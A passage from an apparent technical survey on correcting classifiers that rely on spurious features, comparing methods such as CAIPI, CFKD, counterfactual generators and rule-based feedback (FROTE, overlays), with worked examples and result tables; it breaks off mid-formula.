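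The overlap score is unreliable. LIME often highlighted everything except the marked area. Slany and colleagues regard such an explanation as perfect from a human point of view, but its overlap score is zero.

They suggest two reasons why the added examples did not help. First, the images had no planted spurious feature, and labels alone already gave such high accuracy that corrections had little left to improve. Second, the test images were mostly centred, so the rotated and shifted copies did not resemble them.

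The same network scored 94.7% after ordinary training on 14,000 scans, and Slany and colleagues treat this as evidence for CAIPI because CAIPI needed far fewer images. But the network that received no counterexamples also scored higher than 94.7%, so the advantage can't have come from the counterexamples. Taking the best of 100 rounds also raises CAIPI's figures.

In his thesis, Slany replaced these transformations with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. Changing the numbers slightly produces a new image that still resembles the training images. Slany reports that the autoencoder gave more plausible counterexamples and better explanations than the transformations did. But adding more of these counterexamples did not bring steady improvement, and he says the simpler method has the same problem.

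A user can train an autoencoder on their own images without access to the classifier. Slany's version explained predictions with a gradient method, which the user would have to replace with something like LIME. An autoencoder can also learn the fault it is supposed to correct. If every X-ray of one disease has a hospital tag, the generated X-rays of that disease will probably have one too, unless the user removes or varies the tag in the training images.

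### Language models with logical checks

For tabular data, Slany used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to write the counterexamples and a set of logical rules to check them:

1. A program learns rules for valid records from the labelled data, such as that a bad credit risk goes with low savings.
2. When a prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the language model receives the record, the features that matter and the number of counterexamples to write.
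3. The program checks each new record and rejects any that break the rules.
4. The language model turns the broken rule into a sentence, which becomes part of its instructions for the next round.

The user can also write a new rule in ordinary language, and the language model translates it into logic.

Slany tested the method on five datasets with a planted decoy that copied the label in about 90% of records and was random in the rest. The initial instructions let the language model give the decoy any value from 0 to 10. A counterexample was valid only if the decoy's value was 0 or 1 and differed from the label. When the check rejected a value other than 0 or 1, the program removed that value from the instructions. The forest went through 250 rounds, with one counterexample per correction.

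| Data | Valid without the check | Valid with the check | Correct explanations: no counterexamples | Unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 9.7% | 88.6% | 41.7% | 40.6% | 41.3% |
| Credit | 13.0% | 90.6% | 34.5% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Diabetes | 13.0% | 42.0% | 39.3% | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Breast cancer | 0.0% | 2.9% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Heart disease | 6.6% | 60.6% | 49.7% | 49.8% | 49.9% |

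The experiment mainly shows that the program can repair faulty instructions. The low figures without the check aren't evidence that language models are bad at writing records, because only one of the 11 permitted values was valid for any given label, so choosing at random would have been right 9% of the time.

The forest improved much less than the records did. Checked counterexamples raised average precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, by at most 1.4 points compared with using none. Slany explains that an invalid value can also correct the model, since a decoy value of 7 weakens the decoy's link with the label just as a valid value does. A model that is seldom right for the wrong reasons also gives the check fewer chances to improve the instructions, which would account for the low validity on the breast cancer data.

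Learning the rules from faulty data is risky. A program given the pneumonia records might learn that a record of a patient with asthma is valid only if the risk is low, and would then reject the records the hospital needs. The clinicians should therefore read the rules before using them. Slany suggests taking the constraints from a causal model instead, which would describe what affects the risk rather than just what is correlated with it in the data.

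### Counterexamples for fairness

Slany's thesis also includes FairCAIPI, a version of CAIPI that corrects decisions influenced by a protected attribute such as sex. The test used German credit records for 690 men and 310 women; 72% of the men and 65% of the women were low credit risks.

FairCAIPI uses SHAP to find decisions in which sex had a noticeable influence. It counts such a decision as biased if it favoured a man or went against a woman. For each biased decision, it adds a copy of the example to the training data with the sex changed and the label unchanged. For example, if the model correctly rates a woman as high risk, but partly because of her sex, the copy describes a man with the same finances, also labelled high risk.

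Slany compared this with Reweighing, an established method that adjusts the data before training so that sex and label are unrelated. Both methods require control of only the data. The table shows the rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points. A prediction of low risk counts as acceptance.

| Rate compared | No correction | FairCAIPI | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants accepted | −8.9 | −4.5 | 0.0 |
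| Low-risk applicants accepted | −5.1 | −3.0 | −12.4 |
| High-risk applicants accepted | −26.2 | −15.2 | −24.0 |

Reweighing closed the overall gap, as it is designed to, but more than doubled the gap among low-risk applicants. FairCAIPI narrowed all three gaps without closing any. The gaps may have remained because changing an applicant's sex doesn't change other features that differ between men and women, such as their jobs.

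Accuracy was 73% without correction, 76% with FairCAIPI and 72% with Reweighing. But Slany ran the experiment only once, and the three-point gain with FairCAIPI amounts to nine people in a test set of 300. FairCAIPI also adds a newly labelled applicant in each of its 100 rounds, which may have contributed to the gain.

### Adding the right features to text

Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022) object that deleting wrong features is purely destructive, because it doesn't give the model better features to use instead. Suppose a classifier recognises posts about atheism by an email address. If the user removes the address, the classifier may switch to the name of a university, which is no better.

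Their alternative for text, semantic interactive learning, also lets the user say what should count. In the atheism example, a user could supply words about belief and argument, and a program could make new training posts that contain them. The method replaces LIME with an explainer designed for text.

Constructive feedback takes more effort from the user and is not always more effective. Slany cites a 2022 study by Hagos, Curran and Namee in which marking spurious features worked better than marking relevant ones. A user could do both, removing the email address from some posts and adding relevant words to others.

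### Comparing added data with the gradient penalty

Friedrich and colleagues found that, on images with planted patches, counterexamples roughly matched the gradient penalty only when the user marked the whole patch. Satriani and colleagues tested the two methods, separately and together, on gender classification, where the spurious features were the photographs' existing backgrounds.

They first trained six standard image networks without corrections. They then chose EfficientNet-B0, one of the two best, and ran 22 further experiments on it, varying the method, the number of copies, the choice of images and the explainer. To combine the methods, they added CAIPI's altered copies to the training set and then trained the network with the penalty.

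The table shows results for images that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. In the corrected rows, the explanations come from GradCAM, which uses gradients to find the areas of an image that support a prediction. The last column gives the share of the explanation's total weight that fell on the background.

| Correction | Copies per image | Accuracy | Overlap with the person | Weight on the background |
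|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.6% | 0.32 | 74% |
| CAIPI | 1 | 72.9% | 0.38 | 71% |
| CAIPI | 5 | 66.1% | 0.50 | 58% |
| Gradient penalty | 0 | 71.1% | 0.33 | 67% |
| Both | 1 | 73.3% | 0.49 | 51% |
| Both | 5 | 70.9% | 0.43 | 52% |

The combination with one copy per image achieved nearly the same overlap as CAIPI with five copies, and its accuracy was seven points higher. However, a customer can use it only if the vendor adds the penalty to its training procedure. The penalty alone barely improved the overlap, although it moved some of the explanation's weight away from the background.

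Satriani and colleagues repeated the penalty and combination tests using bounded logit attention, an explainer trained as part of the network. With this explainer and one copy of each confident image, the combination scored 74.9%, slightly above the uncorrected network, and its overlap was 0.46. Overlap figures aren't directly comparable between explainers, because each explainer highlights images differently.

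The choice of images mattered as much as the method. When the combination used GradCAM and five copies of images the network was unsure about, accuracy fell to 64.9% and overlap to 0.24, worse than with no correction. This fits the earlier argument that uncertainty sampling tends to miss confident predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. The paper reports no repeated runs, so some of the differences may be chance.

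Satriani and colleagues also claim that the corrections can make the classifier fairer, because its mistakes were more evenly divided between men and women. Women made up 53.8% of the misclassified people without correction, and 52.0% with CAIPI and five copies of confident images. But the split became more even only because errors rose for both groups and rose more for men. Per 1,000 test images, misclassified women went from about 137 to 176 and misclassified men from about 117 to 163.

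## Judging altered inputs in place of highlighted features

The corrections described so far start from a highlighted feature, so they can't fix a fault that no highlight reveals. Instead, the user can look at a counterfactual, which is an input altered just enough to change the model's prediction, and decide whether the right answer has changed too. If a photograph still shows a blond person after the alteration but the model no longer predicts "blond", the model depends on something other than hair colour.

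### What attributions miss

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, encountered this problem with a network that found ovarian follicles in rat tissue. Toxicologists count two types, primordial and growing, which differ in how many layers of granulosa cells surround the egg cell. The network had high test accuracy, but its attributions did not highlight these layers, which suggested that it was using some other feature but did not show which one.

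Counterfactuals revealed a reliance on follicle size, which is a convenient shortcut because growing follicles are usually larger. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the generator made the follicle bigger and added no cells. The comparison is not quite direct, because the counterfactuals came from a second classifier that Bender and colleagues had trained on cut-out follicles from the same data.

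Attributions score parts of an image, but size, position and overall colour don't belong to any single part. When Bender and colleagues planted a slight colour shift that correlated with the label, attributions marked the whole image. They also planted a copyright tag whose opacity correlated with the label. A highlight on the tag could not show whether the classifier was responding to the tag's presence or its opacity. A counterfactual can also add an object that is missing from the image, such as the hospital tag that LIME could not score, and show that the prediction changes.

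### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

In the same 2023 paper, Bender and colleagues turned this idea into a correction method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, extended the method and tested it on five datasets. Knowledge distillation normally means training one model to imitate another. Here the classifier learns from a teacher, who can be a person:

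1. Generate. Take a training image with label y, choose a different target class, and alter the image until the classifier predicts that class.
2. Ask. Show the teacher both images. The teacher accepts the altered image if it really belongs to the target class, and rejects it if the true class is still y.
3. Label. Give an accepted image the target label and a rejected one the original label.
4. Add the image to the training data.
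5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, then repeat from the first step.

The main example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men. A classifier trained on it to recognise blond hair can learn to treat a male face as evidence against "blond". When the generator alters a photograph of a blond woman until the classifier predicts "not blond", the result is sometimes a blond man. The teacher rejects this image because the hair is still blond. The image is then added to the training data with the label "blond", which increases the number of blond men in the data.

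A rejected image serves the same purpose as a counterexample made from marked features, but nobody has to mark features, and the teacher doesn't need to notice that gender was the cause. In other images from the same task, the generator added or removed make-up and left the hair unchanged. Answering the same question about hair colour corrects that fault too.

The 2025 paper is inconsistent about the fourth step. According to its prose, the user adds every altered image, whether accepted or rejected. Its pseudocode and its rule for automated teachers add only the rejected ones. The 2023 pseudocode added both. The accepted images probably do little to correct the fault, because the classifier already predicts their new label, but anyone reproducing the results should test both versions.

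In 2023 Bender and colleagues altered each image until the classifier gave the target class a probability of 0.8. Training on an image right on the boundary between two classes would barely move the boundary, while altering an image much further risks losing its connection with the original.

### Results on five datasets

Ordinary accuracy would hide the fault that CFKD is meant to correct. The follicle dataset contains 776 small primordial follicles, 459 large growing ones, 155 large primordial ones and 117 small growing ones. A rule based only on size would be right on the first two groups, which make up 82% of the 1,507 images, and wrong on every image in the other two. Bender and colleagues therefore report average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, which is 50% for this rule.

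The experiments compare CFKD with five other methods. DiffAug adds generated images without regard to the classifier's weaknesses. GroupDRO trains the network to do well on the group it handles worst, and DFR reweights the groups and adjusts only the network's last layer. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are attribution-based methods that suppress the spurious feature inside the network. The first four datasets had 1,000 training images each and a very strong spurious correlation.

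| Dataset (spurious feature) | Uncorrected | DiffAug | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
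| Follicle type (size) | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first on four datasets and second on the cancer images. Bender and colleagues describe its lead on those four datasets as wide, but it was only 1.6 points on the blond hair dataset, and the figures have no margins of error.

They also say that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. But in most of the experiments, the CFKD teacher was a network trained on additional data without the spurious correlation. A user who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. The table is best read as an estimate of how well CFKD can do with a very good teacher.

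On the squares and the smiling faces, CFKD still worked when the spurious feature matched the label in every training image, which matters particularly to a user with no contrary cases. DFR and RR-ClArC can't be used in that situation because two of the four groups are empty, but CFKD can fill them with generated images.

CFKD's gains were smaller when the classifier was built on UNI, a large network already trained on tissue images. On the cancer task, CFKD raised the accuracy of a network trained from scratch by 23.4 points. It added 4.6 points to a simple classifier on top of UNI, and 2.7 when UNI was also adjusted to the task. A commercial product is more likely to resemble the UNI-based classifiers.

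### Human, automated and random teachers

Bender and colleagues compared four kinds of teacher on the images of squares, with a weaker spurious correlation and a single round of correction:

- A person looked at each pair of images and chose to keep or discard the altered one.
- An "oracle" network, trained on data without the spurious correlation, kept an altered image if its own prediction differed from the classifier's.
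- A program with a map of the relevant area checked whether the alteration fell mostly inside or outside it.
- A random teacher kept or discarded each image with equal probability.

The person, the oracle and the map all improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. The random teacher reduced it to chance. Bender and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the extra images alone. But the random teacher is a harsh control, because it also adds images with wrong labels, which would damage most classifiers. DiffAug provides better evidence, because it generated its extra images with the same image model as CFKD. It left three of the five scores unchanged and raised the other two by 3.8 and 11.8 points, far less than CFKD did.

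The human workload depends on the number of images. In the 2023 experiments on blond hair, each round used 500 altered images, with up to five rounds (2,500 decisions) for most settings and 12 (6,000 decisions) for the strongest correlation. At five seconds each, 2,500 decisions take about three and a half hours, which is possible for hair colour but expensive if a pathologist has to make them. The follicle classifier needed only 300 decisions, in three rounds of 100. Afterwards, its counterfactuals changed the granulosa cells instead of the size, but Bender and colleagues had no unbiased test set to measure the improvement on.

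A person can also judge a group of similar alterations together. In the 2023 paper, a program arranged the altered images on a map according to what had changed, and the person drew boxes around the clusters to reject. On images with a planted brightness shift, this worked about as well as judging each pair or using the oracle. Judging by group saves time only if the program puts alterations of the same kind close together.

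### Feedback accuracy

A user who runs several rounds must choose which version of the model to keep. Validation accuracy, measured on images set aside from the training data, is as poor a guide here as it was for the pneumonia model. A follicle classifier that stopped using size could lose accuracy on those images while getting better at its real task.

CFKD uses feedback accuracy instead. The user generates counterfactuals from the validation images and calculates

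$$
\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{feedback}}=\frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{total}}},
$$

where N_total is the number of counterfactuals and N_correct is the number the teacher accepts. Suppose a teacher accepts 30 of 200 before retraining. Feedback accuracy is 0.15, so most of the changes that alter the prediction leave the true class as it was. If the teacher accepts 150 of 200 new counterfactuals after retraining, it has risen to 0.75. The user must generate new ones each time, because the old ones show what changed the previous model's predictions.

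Bender and colleagues tested the measure in 2023 on photographs in which brightness matched hair colour perfectly. As they corrected the classifier, feedback accuracy and accuracy on unbiased test images both rose, while validation accuracy fell. On images of colorectal tissue, feedback accuracy and unbiased test accuracy peaked in the same round, but validation accuracy peaked in another.

A high value still doesn't prove that the fault is gone. If the generator can't produce a particular change, such as adding a hospital tag, the teacher will never see that the tag matters. The teacher may also accept an image in which two things changed at once. For example, a photograph altered to have darker hair and less make-up does show someone who isn't blond, even if the make-up was what changed the prediction.

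### Generating images without gradients

Someone with an opaque model can carry out most of CFKD. Judging the images requires no access to the model, and adding them to the training data requires only the ability to retrain it. The difficult step is the first one, generating the images. Bender and colleagues do this with SCE, which builds on ACE, an earlier method that follows the classifier's gradients.

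The reason for using gradients is that a generator has to search for a small change with a large effect. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, write the usual objective as

$$
\mathcal{L}(\tilde x)=f(\tilde x)+\lambda\, s(x,\tilde x).
$$

The loss is f(x̃) + λs(x, x̃), where x is the original image and x̃ the altered one. The classifier's score f is positive for the original class and negative for the other, s measures how different the two images look, and λ sets how much that difference counts. With λ = 2, an altered image with a score of −1.0 and a distance of 0.2 has a loss of −0.6. Another with a score of −1.4 and a distance of 0.6 has a loss of −0.2, so the first is better even though the classifier assigns it to the other class with less confidence. Changing pixels directly to reduce this loss tends to produce noise that people can't see, so generators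 make their changes using an image model that keeps the result realistic.

Sobieski and Biecek train a small network to imitate the classifier, so they don't need the classifier's gradients. Their image model is an autoencoder, like the one Slany used, and represents a picture as a list of typically 512 numbers. They make many small variations of one picture's list, turn each variation back into a picture and submit it to the classifier. The small network learns to use the numbers to predict the classifier's score and the visual distance from the original picture. Because the user owns this network, they can calculate its gradients, which give a direction in which to move the numbers. The same direction also works for other pictures, and the user only has to try several step sizes for each one.

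A direction found from a single photograph changed the predictions for 96.0% of faces in an age task and 97.5% in a smile task. On chest X-rays, the rate ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity. Directions found from five different photographs worked almost equally well but altered faces in visibly different ways, so using several is better for finding unknown faults.

In *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) propose TIME, a method that needs only the classifier's predicted labels. The user sorts the training images by predicted class and teaches Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text, a new "word" for each class. To make a counterfactual, the program converts the picture to noise using the word for its current class, then rebuilds it using the word for the other class. If the prediction doesn't change,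 the program tries again with stronger settings, up to four attempts in all. TIME succeeded on 97.1% of faces for smiling and 89.9% for age. On street scenes, where the classifier decided whether a car should stop, it succeeded on 81.8% but often changed most of the scene, which would make a teacher's job difficult.

The steps of each method determine its cost in queries:

| Method | Output needed | Queries to prepare | Queries per altered image |
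|---|---|---|---|
| Sobieski and Biecek | Scores | One per variation of the first picture | One per distance tried |
| TIME | Labels | One per training image | One to four |

Suppose a hospital wants to alter 1,000 X-rays. With 2,000 variations and 20 distances per image, Sobieski and Biecek's method would take 2,000 + 20,000 = 22,000 queries. With 20,000 training images, TIME would take at most 20,000 + 4,000 = 24,000. Both totals are below the 25,000 queries needed for five LIME explanations at 5,000 each. But every retraining produces a new model, so five rounds would take five times as many queries. TIME also needs a set of images like those the classifier was trained on, which a vendor may not supply.

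A third method, *LeapFactual* (2025), also trains its generator on predicted labels, so it works with classifiers that have no gradients, including human annotators. In its test, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, stood in for a person deciding whether a face was smiling. With the most thorough setting, 99.3% of the altered faces received the intended label.

These success rates measure only how often the prediction changed. The *LeapFactual* paper also reports that altered images with correct labels can serve as new training data. Neither Sobieski and Biecek nor Jeanneret and colleagues retrained the classifier on their images. The choice of generator can decide whether CFKD works. When Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with ACE, the score for smiling hardly changed, but the scores for the squares and the cancer images stayed at the level of the uncorrected network.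 With another generator, DiME, the cancer score fell from 55.3 to 48.4. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures partly to a lack of variety and a bias toward changes that affect few pixels. All these generators use gradients, so the comparison doesn't show whether a gradient-free one is good enough for CFKD. A hospital could check with little effort whether a gradient-free generator is worth trying by generating 50 images and seeing whether they look realistic and show different kinds of change.

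### Altered texts written by a language model

For text, a general language model can write the altered inputs, so there is no need to train a generator. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes one such method, iFlip. The language model receives a text, its predicted label and a target label, and writes a minimally changed version. The program submits this version to the classifier and stops if the classifier predicts the target label. Otherwise, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times.

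The forms of feedback need different levels of access:

- The classifier's confidence requires probabilities.
- Important words found by LIME or SHAP require many queries.
- Important words found by AttnLRP or Gradient × Input require access to the classifier's internals.
- Written criticism, which the language model produces about its own attempt, requires nothing from the classifier beyond its label.

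With OLMo2-7B, a small open model, as the writer, confidence feedback changed the label of 96.4% of film reviews and 78.4% of news articles. Written criticism changed 98.4% and 73.5%. Trying again without feedback achieved similar rates, 96.4% and 74.2%, as did feedback that pointed to random words, with 97.0% and 79.4%. Stopping at the first success mattered much more than the type of feedback. When Wang and colleagues let the language model continue after a success, it often undid its own successful edits, and the rate for news articles with confidence feedback fell to 50.7%.

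The most valuable signal is whether the label has changed, which someone who sees only labels can still observe. The loop takes at most seven queries per text: one for the original, one for the first attempt and five for the revisions. A single LIME explanation would take as many queries as 700 such texts.

Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original texts plus the altered ones. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test texts and, for film reviews, on versions people had rewritten to reverse the verdict. In the inference task, the classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The language model altered the second sentence.

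| Added texts | Film reviews | Rewritten reviews | News topics | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 50.1% | 66.9% | 40.9% |
| iFlip, confidence | 87.9% | 71.1% | 78.6% | 44.1% |
| iFlip, SHAP | 91.3% | 90.3% | 80.3% | 40.3% |
| iFlip, LIME | 91.4% | 90.9% | 78.8% | 38.9% |
| iFlip, written criticism | 90.7% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| Written by people | 92.7% | 91.3% | not available | 58.4% |

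The additions helped with film reviews and news but did little or nothing for the inference task, where texts written by people were far better. On the rewritten reviews, texts guided by LIME or SHAP were much more useful than the others, although they had changed about the same share of predictions. Computing attributions may therefore be worthwhile when the texts are meant for training. However, the augmented sets were twice as large as the originals, and no comparison added the same number of ordinary texts, so some of the gain may come from size alone.

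iFlip has no teacher. The loop stops when the classifier's prediction changes, whether or not the meaning has. Suppose a classifier treats a famous director's name as a sign of a good review. The language model could delete the name from a favourable review and so change the prediction to "negative". Labelling the new text "negative" would strengthen the fault. Someone tuning an opaque model should add CFKD's second step and have a person read each altered text, then label this one "positive" because it is still favourable.

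## Correcting a model with if-then rules

Marking features and judging altered inputs both correct a model one case at a time. A feedback rule covers a whole group of inputs with an if-then statement that describes the group and gives the prediction the model should make for it. The hospital can apply the rule to the model's outputs, which changes decisions immediately, or use it to make training data and have the model retrained.

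### Editing an explanation into a rule

Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, start from a rule surrogate, which they fit to the model's predictions separately for each class. For a model that decides on loans, one of its rules might be:

- If age > 30 and income > 50,000 and education = Master's, then approve.

The part of a rule before "then" is the clause. It joins conditions with "and", and each condition names a feature, a comparison and a value. An expert who sees a prediction and the rule behind it can add or delete a condition, change a value or comparison, or change the label. If a lender lowers its age limit from 30 to 26, the expert only replaces one number. The system stores the old rule, the new rule and a way of converting records from one to the other.

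The expert has to understand the conditions in a rule. In one experiment by Daly and colleagues, a surrogate predicted that a bank customer would open a deposit account if the last phone call had lasted more than 280 seconds and an employment indicator was −3 or lower. A marketing manager could judge the first condition but might have no opinion about the second. Daly and colleagues consider their approach most useful for features that people understand, such as an age limit.

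*FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) represents a feedback rule as a pair (s, π), where s is the clause and π gives the probability of each label when the clause is true. Usually π gives one label a probability of 1. An expert who is less sure could give "high risk" a probability of 0.8 instead.

The coverage of a rule is the set of records that satisfy its clause:

$$
\mathrm{cov}(s,D)=\{(x,y)\in D : x \text{ satisfies } s\}.
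$$

Here D is the dataset, x a record and y its label. Coverage depends only on the features, so a user can calculate it without querying the model. If 800 of 10,000 applicants are over 26, earn more than 50,000 and have a Master's degree, the new loan rule covers 8% of them. Calculating coverage before applying a rule can reveal mistakes. If an expert had a small group in mind but the rule covers 60% of the records, a condition is probably missing or a comparison is reversed.

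### Resolving conflicts

Two rules conflict if some record satisfies both clauses and the rules give it different labels or probabilities. Suppose one clinician writes "if asthma, then high risk" and another writes "if age < 30 and blood pressure is normal, then low risk". A 25-year-old with asthma and normal blood pressure satisfies both clauses.

Alkan and colleagues list three ways to resolve this:

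- Exclude the overlap from both rules. The second rule gains the condition "no asthma". The first has to exclude young patients with normal blood pressure, and because a clause can only join conditions with "and", this takes two rules: "asthma and age ≥ 30" and "asthma and abnormal blood pressure".
- Write a new rule for the overlap that mixes the two answers. With equal weights, the 25-year-old has a 0.5 probability of being labelled high risk. If the hospital trusts the first clinician three times as much as the second, the probability is 0.75.
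- Ask the experts to agree on an answer.

Excluding the overlap is easy to automate, but then no rule covers the 25-year-old and the original model's prediction stands. That is a bad outcome here because the first clinician was trying to correct how that model treats asthma. Mixing the answers works for training data, which can contain both labels, but a rule with a probability of 0.5 doesn't give a decision for an individual case. For a medical question, the third option is usually worth the extra time.

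Conflicts between rules become common as rules accumulate. Alkan and colleagues experimented with artificially altered rules and, for some datasets, could not find a set of 15 or 20 compatible rules even among 500 candidates.

A rule can also contradict the training data. *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input* (Nair, 2023) explicitly trades off keeping expert rules against fitting the data. Its method builds a new model entirely from rules and adds a penalty of c × n for each expert rule it leaves out, where n is the number of training records. With 10,000 records and c = 0.05, the method drops an expert's rule only if that avoids roughly 500 errors. If a regulation requires a rule, the method can make it compulsory. A vendor's customer can get a similar effect by varying the number of training examples that follow the rule.

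### Changing decisions without retraining

The system that Daly and colleagues propose, called an overlay, sits between the user and the model. It handles each new record as follows:

1. Submit the record to the model and read the prediction.
2. Look for a stored edit whose old or new clause fits the record.
3. Work out which label the edit calls for. If the record satisfies the new clause, this is the new rule's label. If it satisfies only the old clause, this is the opposite label.
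4. If the prediction already agrees, return it.
5. Otherwise, alter the record and submit it to the model again.
6. Return an answer. With a hard constraint, this is the label from step 3, whatever the model predicts for the altered record. With a soft constraint, it is the model's second prediction.

The alteration in step 5 moves the record to the matching side of the old rule. If e is the old clause, e′ the new one and t the alteration, and the expert has not changed the label, then t has to satisfy

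$$
e'(x)=1 \iff e(t(x))=1 .
$$

A model that has learned the old policy rejects an applicant who is 28, earns 60,000 and has a Master's degree. She satisfies the new clause (age > 26) but not the old one (age > 30), so the overlay changes the age in her record to 31 (the old limit plus a margin of 1) and resubmits the record. If the model now approves the loan, her age caused the rejection, and both kinds of constraint return "approve".

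Now suppose she has also missed several loan payments, and the model rejects her at both 28 and 31. The hard constraint still returns "approve", because she meets the three conditions in the rule. The soft constraint returns "reject", because the model rejects her for the missed payments, which the policy change did not affect. Soft constraints therefore suit an expert who wants to change one criterion and leave the others to the model, while hard constraints suit a rule that has to apply without exception, such as a legal requirement.

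The same method can tighten a rule. If the lender raises the age limit from 26 to 30, the overlay changes a 28-year-old's age to 25 and checks whether the model rejects the application. For a categorical feature, it substitutes another value. If the expert changes "Master's" to "Doctorate" in a rule, the overlay lists applicants with doctorates as having Master's degrees, and gives those with Master's degrees a different, randomly chosen qualification.

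A soft constraint can fail because the surrogate only approximates the model. If the model becomes more lenient at 33, changing the applicant's age to 31 will not help her, even though she qualifies under the new policy. The user can look for the model's threshold by submitting her record with ages 31, 32, 33 and 34, and then set a larger margin for age.

Soft constraints are also limited to answers that the model would give for some other record. Suppose the hospital's surrogate contains "if asthma, then low risk", and the clinician changes the label to "high risk". The overlay would remove asthma from the record and submit it again. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, a patient with low blood pressure had a 0.30 probability of high risk with asthma and 0.40 without it. Both are below 0.5, so the answer would still be "low risk". Removing asthma stops it from lowering the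 predicted risk but can't make it raise the risk, so the hospital would need a hard constraint or retraining to get the clinician's label.

Daly and colleagues simulated the expert with a second set of rules. Whenever the surrogate's rule for a record differed from the simulated expert's rule, the program entered the expert's rule as feedback. They used logistic regression on four datasets and repeated each experiment 50 times.

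In the first experiment, the model began with 20% of the data and the experimenters retrained it as more arrived. Soft constraints improved accuracy between retrainings and usually did better than hard ones. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where the task was to tell whether a finished board was a win. Hard constraints did best there because exact rules decide the answer. In the second experiment, the overlay's model was trained on only the first 20%. This made little difference on data about forged banknotes, but on tic-tac-toe another model overtook the soft constraints after its first retraining.

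The third experiment started with a model trained on only 2% of the data (11 records for the breast cancer dataset). Soft constraints soon fell behind active learning, which received 200 further labels and retrained the model after every ten. Hard constraints quickly overtook it. Daly and colleagues take this as evidence that a rule can have more effect than a label. That is plausible, but a real expert would know less than the simulated one, whose rules came from all of the data, including the test records, and were 99.2% accurate by themselves on tic-tac-toe.

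### Turning a rule into training data

FROTE, short for Feedback Rule-Based Oversampling Technique, uses rules to change the training data. Alkan and colleagues treat the training algorithm as a black box that takes data in and returns a model. The procedure has eight steps:

1. If the user may change existing rows, relabel those that contradict a rule, or drop them.
2. Train the model and calculate its score on the objective described below.
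3. Collect the rows that each rule covers. These are the base rows.
4. Select a batch of base rows, for example at random.
5. Make a new row from each one and give it the label that the rule calls for.
6. Train the model again with the new rows added.
7. Keep the batch if the score improves. Otherwise discard it.
8. Return to step 3 until the user's limit on retrainings or added rows is reached.

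Step 5 adapts SMOTE, an established method for adding examples of a rare class. For each base row, the program finds the five most similar rows that satisfy the same rule and picks one of them at random. For a numerical feature, the new value lies somewhere between the two:

$$
\text{new}=\text{base}+\omega\,(\text{neighbour}-\text{base}),
$$

where ω is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the base row describes an applicant aged 27 who earns 52,000, and the neighbour is 31 and earns 60,000. If ω is 0.25, the new applicant is 28 and earns 54,000. For a category, the program uses the commonest value among the five neighbours, so if three rent their homes and two own them, the new applicant rents. The label is "approve" even if the lender rejected the base applicant under the old policy.

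Interpolation keeps the new rows closer to real ones than randomising a feature does. But it needs existing rows to start from, and a new policy may cover people whom the lender has rarely seen. If fewer than six rows satisfy a rule, FROTE temporarily removes the condition whose removal brings in the most rows. For example, it might ignore education when looking for similar applicants. It would then set the education of each new row to "Master's", so that it satisfies the full rule.

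The main obstacle with an opaque model is the number of retrainings. In their experiments, Alkan and colleagues allowed 200 rounds and usually capped the added rows at half the size of the original dataset. For a dataset of 10,000 records, this would mean up to 5,000 new rows, or 25 per round if spread evenly, and 201 training runs including the first. Scoring each new model on all the records would also take at least two million queries.

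A hospital that pays for each retraining could make batches of 100, 500 and 2,000 rows, order one retraining for each, and keep the best model. It would lose fine control over which rows to keep, and Alkan and colleagues did not test so few rounds. If the vendor hides its training data, the hospital can use its own records as base rows but has to skip step 1.

### The objective

The objective balances two aims: following the rules on the records they cover, and leaving performance elsewhere intact. FROTE looks for training data that reduce

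$$
J=\sum_{r}\Pr(X\in C_r)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_1(M(X),Y_r)\mid X\in C_r\bigr]+\Pr(X\notin C)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_2(M(X),Y)\mid X\notin C\bigr].
$$

M is the retrained model, C_r is the group covered by rule r, and C is all the groups together. Y_r is the label given by the rule, and Y is the ordinary label. L₁ and L₂ measure error, the first part of J by comparing predictions with the rules' labels and the second by comparing them with the ordinary labels in the original kind of data. Alkan and colleagues report 1 − J, so higher is better. They use the share of predictions that agree with the rules for covered records and the F1 score for the rest.

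Suppose the new loan rule covers 8% of applicants. Before retraining, the model agrees with the rule for 25% of them, and its score on all other applicants is 0.86. After retraining, agreement rises to 90% and the score elsewhere falls to 0.85. The overall score rises from

$$
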